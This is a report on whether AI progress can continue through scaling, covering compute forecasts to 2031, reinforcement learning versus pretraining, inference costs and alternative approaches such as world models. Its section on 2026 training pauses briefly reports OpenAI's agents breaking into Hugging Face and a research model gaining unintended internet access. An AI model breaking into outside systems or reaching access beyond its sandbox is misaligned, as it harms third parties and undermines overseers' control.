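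Compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, or 3.9-fold a year, and 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, or 2.2-fold a year. At the past rate of fivefold a year, it would grow 25-fold over the first period and 125-fold over the second. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at 3.9-fold a year and almost three years at 2.2-fold. Most of the slowdown comes after 2029, so a developer could follow this path for three more years before outsiders noticed much change.

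The forecast for 2030 is in line with other work. Nesov's 10²⁹ FLOP is half of Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹. The *International AI Safety Report* cites forecasts that the largest runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits, which from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would mean about 6 × 10²⁸. The report also describes growth at current rates as technically feasible until around 2030, which it calculates would mean a 3,000-fold increase. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the 125-fold figure is much closer to the other estimates.

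Nesov expects models to improve less from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028, for three reasons. The increase in compute is smaller. Developers will also have used up a one-time gain from using a smaller share of a model's parameters per token. He expects that share to fall from one in eight to one in thirty in the largest models by 2028, which is worth about as much as doubling compute, and then to stay there. Finally, the data shortage gets worse, so repeated data and oversized models waste more of the compute.

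After allowing for sparsity and the data shortage, Nesov guesses that the 2028 model will have about 20 times the effective pretraining compute of the 2026 model. He expects the next step to be about 1.5 times smaller on a logarithmic scale, or about a sevenfold increase. At 12 ECI points per tenfold increase, the middle estimate from the comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the first step adds about 16 points over two years and the second about 10 over three. Pretraining's yearly contribution would fall by more than half, from about 8 points to between 3 and 4. These figures leave out RL, inference and new methods, and Nesov warns that an unexpected advance could overturn the forecast at any time.

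### What a slowdown would do to progress

Ord, who argues that every form of scaling yields steady gains at exponential cost, expects the effects sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he predicted only a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought that developers still had room to increase RL training, and that new chips and engineering improvements would keep scores rising in the meantime. The record ECI scores in November are therefore consistent with his forecast.

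*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would stay fast even if AI's share of the economy stopped rising, because better methods make the use of compute about three times as efficient each year and better chips add a further factor of 1.4. Together, these increase effective compute 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

That calculation assumes that methods would improve just as quickly with fewer new chips for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. Researchers improve those methods by running experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement can be harder to find than the last. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the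 result is:

g_horizon = γ(1 + r) · g_compute

The two g terms are yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale. γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and r measures how quickly methods improve as experimental compute grows. The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and uses about 0.95 for r. With these values, horizons grow at nearly the same rate as compute, and halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

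If spending stayed flat, training compute would grow only as chips improved, by 1.4-fold a year. Applying r to that rate gives a further gain of about 1.4-fold a year from better methods, so effective compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year. A tenfold increase would take about 3.5 years instead of 1.6.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Horizons rose roughly in a straight line with compute when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after an adjustment for larger models that had seen too little data. The largest models still fell slightly below the line, and two families are a small sample.

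They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025. A one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of their data is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% success would be delayed by seven years rather than two.

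If growth in a developer's total research compute slowed in the same proportion as Nesov projects for the largest training runs after 2028, each doubling of the time horizon would take about 1.7 times as long under the model. A doubling every four months would become one about every seven months.

OpenAI's spending plans have changed since 2025, so the exact dates matter less than the relationship between compute and horizons, which is also open to dispute. The model assumes that horizons have grown at a constant rate, but METR's January 2026 revision raised the measured rate since GPT-4. The model also assumes that a shortage of compute, not researchers, holds back better methods. In a version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

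The model rules out rapid progress from software alone, so AI systems that do research themselves would be a bigger challenge to it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI advances would soon happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled general forecasters.

### The training pauses of 2026

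Developers also slowed their own training several times in 2026 for safety or security reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped RL training of its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and its isolated test environments. Its largest planned RL run was paused for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing a model for that reason.

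In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training resumed on 1 October. Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these measures were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

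The delay most relevant to scaling is Anthropic's. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said that no incident had caused the decision, and that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors.

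Outsiders can't check the original start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic's own documents describe the plan and the delay. But the company had already told investors in a 26 October stock-market filing that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

Its effect on scaling is small. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks, which adds roughly one ECI point. The actual loss may be smaller, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover some of the lost time. New chips may also arrive during the wait, which would allow a larger run in January.

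Repeated delays would slow growth more. If developers increased compute fivefold with each yearly generation but waited six extra weeks each time, growth would fall to about 4.2-fold a year. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading American developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, although that rule would restrict research more than the training run itself.

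None of these announcements reported that larger runs had stopped producing gains. A developer could use safety as an excuse for a disappointing run, but OpenAI restarted its largest RL run within weeks, and Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run, not cancelled it. A gap between releases in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that returns to scale have fallen.

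## Can reasoning training and longer thinking replace larger models?

Reasoning training and longer thinking can substitute for a larger model for a while, but probably not permanently. Both are forms of scaling, since reasoning training uses more training compute and longer thinking uses more compute per answer. Early gains from reinforcement learning (RL) cost developers very little because they had been spending almost nothing on it, and that advantage is mostly gone. The few controlled experiments also suggest that RL improves a model more when the model has had more pretraining.

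### How developers make a reasoning model

A developer starts with a pretrained model and usually trains it on some examples of worked reasoning. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per round. An attempt can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, which developers call thinking, followed by a solution. In the simplest scoring method, a program gives a right answer 1 point and a wrong answer 0.

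The training program then compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Over thousands of rounds, habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or trying a second method, become more common.

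When training compares each of 16 attempts at a problem with their average, the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt gets at least one right answer in 16 tries only 15% of the time, while a model with a 10% chance does so 81% of the time. The starting model therefore determines which problems it can learn from, which is why developers can't skip pretraining. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from self-play alone, but Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward.

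### Why longer thinking raises scores

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so an immediate answer gets very little. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, it does more computation, and each step can build on the earlier ones because the model reads them as it continues.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. In one, about 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds a similar return to thinking in several other models and tests, though some models level off below 80%.

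Ord also tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model it was probably developed from. When both wrote answers of the same length, RL brought a modest improvement. Most of the gain came from Sonnet 3.7's ability to use answers about 30 times as long well.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it scored close to o1. Because the company described its method, outsiders could estimate the cost. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* put the RL stage at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining the underlying model, V3. Khatri and colleagues later cited DeepSeek's own figure for R1-Zero, a sister model trained without worked examples. Its RL training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, which would cost about $200,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's count is better evidence than an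 outside estimate. By either figure, a small amount of additional training greatly improved an existing model.

### What extra RL compute buys

The two o1 charts are easier to compare in terms of odds. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 16, or about 4 for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by only about 4, or 2 for each tenfold increase. RL would therefore need four tenfold increases to improve the odds 16-fold, which is the basis for Ord's best-known estimate that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match 100 times more thinking. OpenAI's later training curve for o3 is consistent with this. A 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, which slightly more than doubles the odds for each tenfold increase.

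That is close to the factor of 2.2 that Mertens and colleagues found for training compute on MMLU-Pro. But the tests differ, and competition mathematics, with its checkable answers, is the kind that suits RL best.

Ord believes that RL compares much worse with pretraining than those two factors suggest. Two earlier estimates found that 100 times more pretraining compute, the size of a step between early GPT versions, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he concludes that matching one such step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. His figure is uncertain because one of the earlier estimates comes from work on board games and both predate reasoning models. If RL needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, the figure would be about 30,000.

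A plausible reason for the poor returns is that pretraining corrects the model on every token, while RL gives a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

The most thorough published measurements come from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

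R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^B)

R is the share solved after RL compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as training continues. Cₘ is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, B was about 2, so a developer gets half the gain at Cₘ, 90% of it at three times Cₘ and 99% at ten times Cₘ. Another tenfold increase would add almost nothing. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half.

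OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3 was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase, which seems to contradict this. A likely explanation is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model fixed and reused the same 53,000 problems, whereas OpenAI could add new ones. If so, RL needs a growing supply of good problems as well as more chips.

Better methods can also raise the maximum performance a model reaches. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but improved final performance.

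### How long RL can grow cheaply

OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1 and said it had used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI took this to mean compute for reinforcement learning (RL). In 2025 it calculated that if such increases continued every few months, RL would probably use as much compute as the largest training runs by 2026. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as training compute in general, which was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four.

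xAI had apparently reached that point by July 2025, when it showed a chart of Grok 4's training in which the RL stage was about as large as pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 version of his argument, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase from the other leading companies. A month later he allowed for one or two.

Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute lets a model reach the same score with about a third as many tokens. The best evidence is that o3 matched o1's score in this way. He sees the same pattern between GPT-5 and o3, but he infers GPT-5's tenfold increase in RL from the result, so that comparison isn't an independent check. The cost of a tenfold increase depends on how large RL already is compared with pretraining.

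If he is right, the saving on inference can pay for the extra RL, provided people use the model enough. The table shows how much use that takes, in multiples of the pretraining cost. The last column gives the minimum that inference would have to cost over the model's life, without the extra RL, for a two-thirds saving to cover the cost of that RL.

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Increase in total training compute | Inference bill needed |
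|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09-fold | 0.14 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8-fold | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5-fold | 14 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2-fold | 135 |

Each row gives the same improvement but costs ten times as much as the one above it. If pretraining costs $500 million, the low end of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, inference would cost about $7 billion in the third row and almost $70 billion in the fourth.

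Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic still spends about 27% of that on serving customers, as it did in the first half of the year, its spending on serving would take seven or eight months to reach $7 billion and more than six years to reach $70 billion. The third step therefore looks affordable for a leading company if the trained model, or updates built on it, stays in use for seven or eight months, but the fourth step doesn't look affordable unless usage grows enormously.

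These calculations slightly understate the cost of RL. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips run at a smaller share of their peak speed in RL than in pretraining, because RL consists largely of generating attempts. The same number of operations therefore costs more in RL.

Epoch AI also warned that suitable problems might run out, and that nobody knew how well RL would work in fields where a program can't easily check the answer. In METR's November 2026 results, models were still weaker at judgement than at coding, which suggests that this problem remains.

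### Does RL add more to a better-pretrained model?

Pretraining and RL are substitutes if more of one makes extra amounts of the other less useful, and complements if it makes them more useful. OpenAI's decision to give GPT-5 a smaller pretraining run and more RL doesn't show which they are, because a company short of chips may have to choose between them even if they work best together.

Testing the question on flagship models would be extremely expensive. Shen and colleagues used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right. Because the researchers could vary pretraining and RL separately, in 36 combinations, they could measure how each affected the return on the other.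 Their results fit this formula:

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved and C is RL compute. The term f(L) is the share solved at a reference amount of RL compute, C₀, by a model with pretraining loss L, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If pretraining and RL were substitutes, g would shrink as pretraining grew.

Instead, g rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84), and larger models had a small further advantage. Better-pretrained models also scored higher at any given amount of RL. For example, if g were 4 points per tenfold increase in RL compute for a lightly pretrained model and 6 for a heavily pretrained one, a hundredfold increase would widen the gap between them by 4 points.

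Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained mostly on mathematical text. They gave the same RL training to 14 versions of the model, which had been pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pretraining again improved faster and performed better at the end.

Model size seems to help as well. Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 17 billion active parameters, and it overtook their 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. The two models also differ in design, so size may not explain the whole gap. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly reports that the best model size grows as a power law with training compute.

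The chess experiments also suggest how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. With little compute, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As the budget for a model with 20 million parameters grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. By the fitted formula, the best share also rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. RL compute should therefore grow somewhat faster than pretraining compute, but both should grow.

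These percentages may not hold for flagship models. Shen and colleagues' largest pretraining runs used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 14 million times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Also, g shrank when strong models came close to solving all the easy puzzles. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact split because it appeared in both chess and mathematics.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use abilities it already has. In the chess models, RL did some of both. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

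RL consistently raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed. In the larger models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did. RL therefore mainly made models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, while pretraining increased the number of puzzles they could solve at all.

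This would help explain why GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, seemed to gain less from scale than Claude Mythos. It also suggests that a developer that stopped enlarging its base models would get less and less from RL.

### The dispute over what thinking costs

Ord concluded in 2025 that developers had little room left to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply, and that most further gains would have to come from longer thinking. Developers pay for that thinking every time a model is used, so he expected the cost of running the best models to rise by orders of magnitude.

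Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that harder tasks often need more steps, so the first users of a new ability pay heavily. But it argued that the high cost doesn't last, because smaller models catch up with older large ones, often through distillation, while developers teach models to reason in fewer words and chips get cheaper.

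According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

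The institute earlier estimated that prices were falling much faster, but Epoch AI considers that estimate poor evidence here because it leaves out reasoning models. OpenAI measured a lower cost per task for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that costs were still falling quickly in late 2026.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. The cost of doing last year's hardest task can fall tenfold while the cost of doing this year's hardest task rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices for a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. A customer who can wait a year benefits from the falling prices, but a developer selling the best model available always has to pay for the newest, most expensive kind of thinking.

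A higher bill doesn't necessarily mean worse value, because models are also taking on bigger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates spending more compute on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. Only the first makes AI more expensive relative to the work it does. Redwood estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. At that ratio, AI would cost $3 for a job that takes $100 of human labour and $24 for one that takes $800.

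The 3% figure includes only the cost of successful attempts. At a 50% success rate, a user also pays for about one failed attempt per success, which roughly doubles the cost before counting the time spent checking the work. The ratio would be much higher for specialist work if the human costs are based on METR's baseline times, which are too long for specialists. Even so, the ratio would have to rise a lot before thinking became too expensive to be useful.

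Epoch AI's second objection was that Ord based the 10,000-fold figure on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. His preprint reproduces a later version of the o1 chart that has the numbers, and they confirm the hundredfold range. But two models from one company are still weak evidence for a general rule. Epoch AI also noted that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older method, so developers have probably raised the return on RL since o3. This is a fair criticism of the exact figure, but the same experiments also show returns flattening sharply on a fixed model and set of problems, which supports Ord's broader worry.

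Scarce chips could keep thinking expensive even if it becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that, if trends continue, compute will run short for the long tasks AI agents carry out. Customers who want the best models would then pay more, while everyday users would move to smaller ones.

### Costs that recur and costs that don't

A training run costs the same however many questions the model answers, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. Suppose a developer could reach a certain quality either with $1 billion of extra training or with longer thinking that costs 10 cents more per answer. Training is cheaper only if the model gives more than 10 billion answers. Companies with hundreds of millions of users therefore have good reason to train more, while someone who needs a single proof or drug design is better off paying for longer thinking.

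A larger pretraining run usually produces a model that costs more per token to run. More RL doesn't make the model's answers more expensive unless they get longer.

Training is a recurring cost for a company that has to keep up with competitors. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 12% of research compute spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax, similar to or somewhat above OpenAI's share in 2024. The rest went to other research, which a company has to keep funding to produce the next model.

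Longer thinking weakens the common argument that spending on data centres makes sense only if larger training runs keep producing better models. Developers can use many of the same chips to answer questions, so heavy demand for thinking could keep the data centres busy even if the next pretraining run disappointed. To justify the investment, though, revenue would have to grow roughly in step with the compute customers use, because each extra hour of thinking needs more chips, while a training run's cost is spread over more answers as usage grows.

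## Could a different kind of AI system do without scaling?

On the evidence available in late 2026, a different kind of AI system probably could not do without scaling. Several alternatives to ever-larger language models do well on narrow tests with very little compute, but none has matched the leading language models across a broad range of work. Most would also need a lot of compute to match them.

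The case for an alternative starts with how much less experience people need to learn a skill than AI systems do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of driving. A learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour the learner drives about 1,500 miles, so the cars have had more than 100,000 times as much practice. This overstates people's advantage, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo's cars kept adding miles long after they could drive, but the gap is still enormous.

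### World models

A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025. He accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but thinks they can't reach human-level intelligence.

Most AI models that produce text or video predict the raw data, word by word or pixel by pixel. LeCun argues that this can't work for the physical world, because most details are unpredictable. A model of a windy street would waste its effort on the position of every leaf. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description instead. One network, the encoder E, turns an observation into a short list of numbers. Another, the predictor P, takes the list for the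 present observation x and an action a, and estimates the list for the next observation y. In simplified form, training reduces:

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted description and the actual one. Training could shrink that term to zero by giving every observation the same, useless description. The penalty R prevents this, and λ sets its weight. In LeJEPA, a version from November 2025, R pushes the descriptions towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

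To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions inside the model and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun hopes this will fix weak planning and the need for so much practice, since the system can rule out a bad action without taking it. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command.

Some of these models are tiny. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues published in March 2026, has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU. Cuth (2026) reports in *Inside LeWorldModel* that it plans 48 times faster than its closest rival built on a large model. That result comes from a few specific control tasks, and a general version might not be cheap to train. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, also took only eight GPUs and about a month to train.

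A November 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku offers a stronger argument against relying on scale. The researchers prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't settle some questions about what would have happened otherwise, however much data it has. For example, if an unknown current pushes a boat off course, the model can't determine where the boat would have ended up had it steered differently in the same current. Their method combines the observed outcome with the model's predictions for other actions. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining. The work has not yet been peer-reviewed, and simulators are much tidier than the real world.

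The same research group has also found serious limits. In May 2026 it proved that LeJEPA can recover the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, but only if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data cover the possibilities evenly. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test with a simulated two-joint robot arm. With evenly spread data, the model's estimates explained about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. With data from an arm pursuing a goal, they never explained more than half. Most recordings of drivers, factory robots and office workers also show the pursuit of goals, so a company might have to collect exploratory data specially. On a companion benchmark, current world models proved brittle.

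LeCun's best-known argument for world models compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child sees. As IT之家 reported on 30 November, he estimates that nearly all public text amounts to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes, at about 2 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. He concludes that text alone will never be enough.

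The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is less certain. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so those terabytes contain much less new information than their size suggests, and people born blind learn to reason without them. The leading developers also train on images and video, so the argument doesn't apply to their current models. If LeCun is right that sensory data is what's missing, developers would need to process more data.

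His more recent work makes a better case for efficiency. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, compares ways of training a text model so that its internal representations match those of image models. Training it to pair two descriptions of the same scene took 42 times fewer samples than training it to predict the next token. A text model with 109 million parameters matched the image models better than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion. These results only measure how well the representations match, so a small model that scores well may not be able to write software or answer a legal question.

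Investors have given LeCun's company, AMI Labs, $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* lists Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm as the lead investors, and Nvidia as another investor. It also notes that AMI had no product or research results of its own at the time. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the $1.03 billion would cover about nine days of compute and infrastructure. IBM reports that LeCun expects the work to take years to reach commercial use.

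World models and language models may be compatible. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats a language model as a special case of a world model, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is what happens next. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, add a JEPA-style term to ordinary language-model training to get more from the same data. If such hybrids work, the companies with the largest language models could adopt them quickly.

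### Learning from experience alone

Language models start with a record of what people have written, and developers add RL afterwards. Some researchers want to leave out the human record and let a system learn everything by trial and error. A basic method, temporal-difference learning, estimates how good each situation is and corrects the estimate after every step:

V ← V + η(r + V′ − V)

V is the estimated value of the current situation, V′ is the estimate for the next situation, r is any reward received in between, and η sets the size of the correction. If a game program puts its chance of winning at 0.5, makes a move, and then puts it at 0.7, an η of 0.1 raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.52. The program learns from every move without waiting for the result of the game. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described the method mathematically in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later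 found that the brain's dopamine system appears to work similarly.

Supporters expect this to produce systems that keep learning after release and find strategies no person has written down. The best demonstration is still DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017. Given only the rules of chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate practice games, so dropping human data saved time but not compute.

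Chess also has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, whereas most work has none of these. A system learning to run a company by trial and error would make its mistakes on a real company, and might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. A good world model would help because the system could practise inside it, which is why LeCun wants to combine world models with learning by trial and error. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, left DeepMind to found a company that works on learning from experience. However, no system of this kind has yet shown broad ability outside games and simulators.

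### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers of the value of scale. He now divides the field's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research, "just with big computers". He says models generalise much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but is worse on the job than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

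His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has disclosed almost nothing about its method. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported claims that its first model updates its own parameters while it reads. Today's models have fixed parameters once training ends, so they forget a document when the conversation closes unless another program stores it. A model that kept learning could become better at a particular job, as an employee does. In earlier attempts, models lost old knowledge or their safety training. Globes relied on an investor's remarks, unnamed experts and one researcher's post about an anonymous company's model, and it gave no test score.

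SSI is very well funded for a company with just over 50 employees. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a total of $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Globes suggests that Nvidia will probably get its money back through GPU sales. In July, SSI gained access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). So although Sutskever thinks scaling the current recipe won't be enough, he isn't saying that compute no longer matters.

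### Joining neural networks to rules

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which is good at recognising patterns, with explicit rules or a search program, which can apply logic without mistakes. Marcus urged the field to work on such systems, and on explicit models of the world, in his 2020 article *The Next Decade in AI*. He repeated the advice in March 2026, when he declared that scaling had failed at Meta and xAI.

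DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, shows how the combination works. A rule-based program first deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the program tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10. A bad suggestion from the language model could not make a proof wrong, because only the rules could add a step to it.

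This approach is meant to fix reliability, and in the earlier example of a 20-step job, a good checker would help more than a thousandfold increase in training compute. A model that gets each step right 82.9% of the time finishes the job 2% of the time, and the extra compute raises that to 68%. If a rule-based program instead caught every wrong step and gave the weaker model up to four tries at each, the model's chance of getting a step right would be 1 − 0.171⁴, or 99.9%, and it would finish the job 98% of the time.

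The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a program can check every step. Mathematics and some programming come close to that, but nobody has a set of rules for checking whether a marketing plan is sound. The rules also can't correct a neural network's mistranslation of the problem, so the rule-based part will reason correctly from a false starting point. Where checking is possible, developers of large language models already use it, both in RL training and when their models run code or write formal proofs, so this alternative has partly merged with the approach that Marcus criticises.

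### Program search

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, not the number of skills a system already has. He favours program search, in which a system looks for a short program that explains a few examples, then applies that program to a new case. In 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to develop the idea.

Searching for the right program is hard because there are so many possible ones. With 100 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill with blue", there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, programs five steps long. If a neural network can narrow each step to five likely operations, only 5⁵, or 3,125, are left. Chollet therefore wants neural networks to guide the search, but he wants the answer to be a program that can be checked against every example.

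In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far search can go without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the program that best compresses the examples, which favours short rules that leave few errors. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035. AlexNot's best-known score is on the test Chollet designed to tell learning from memory.

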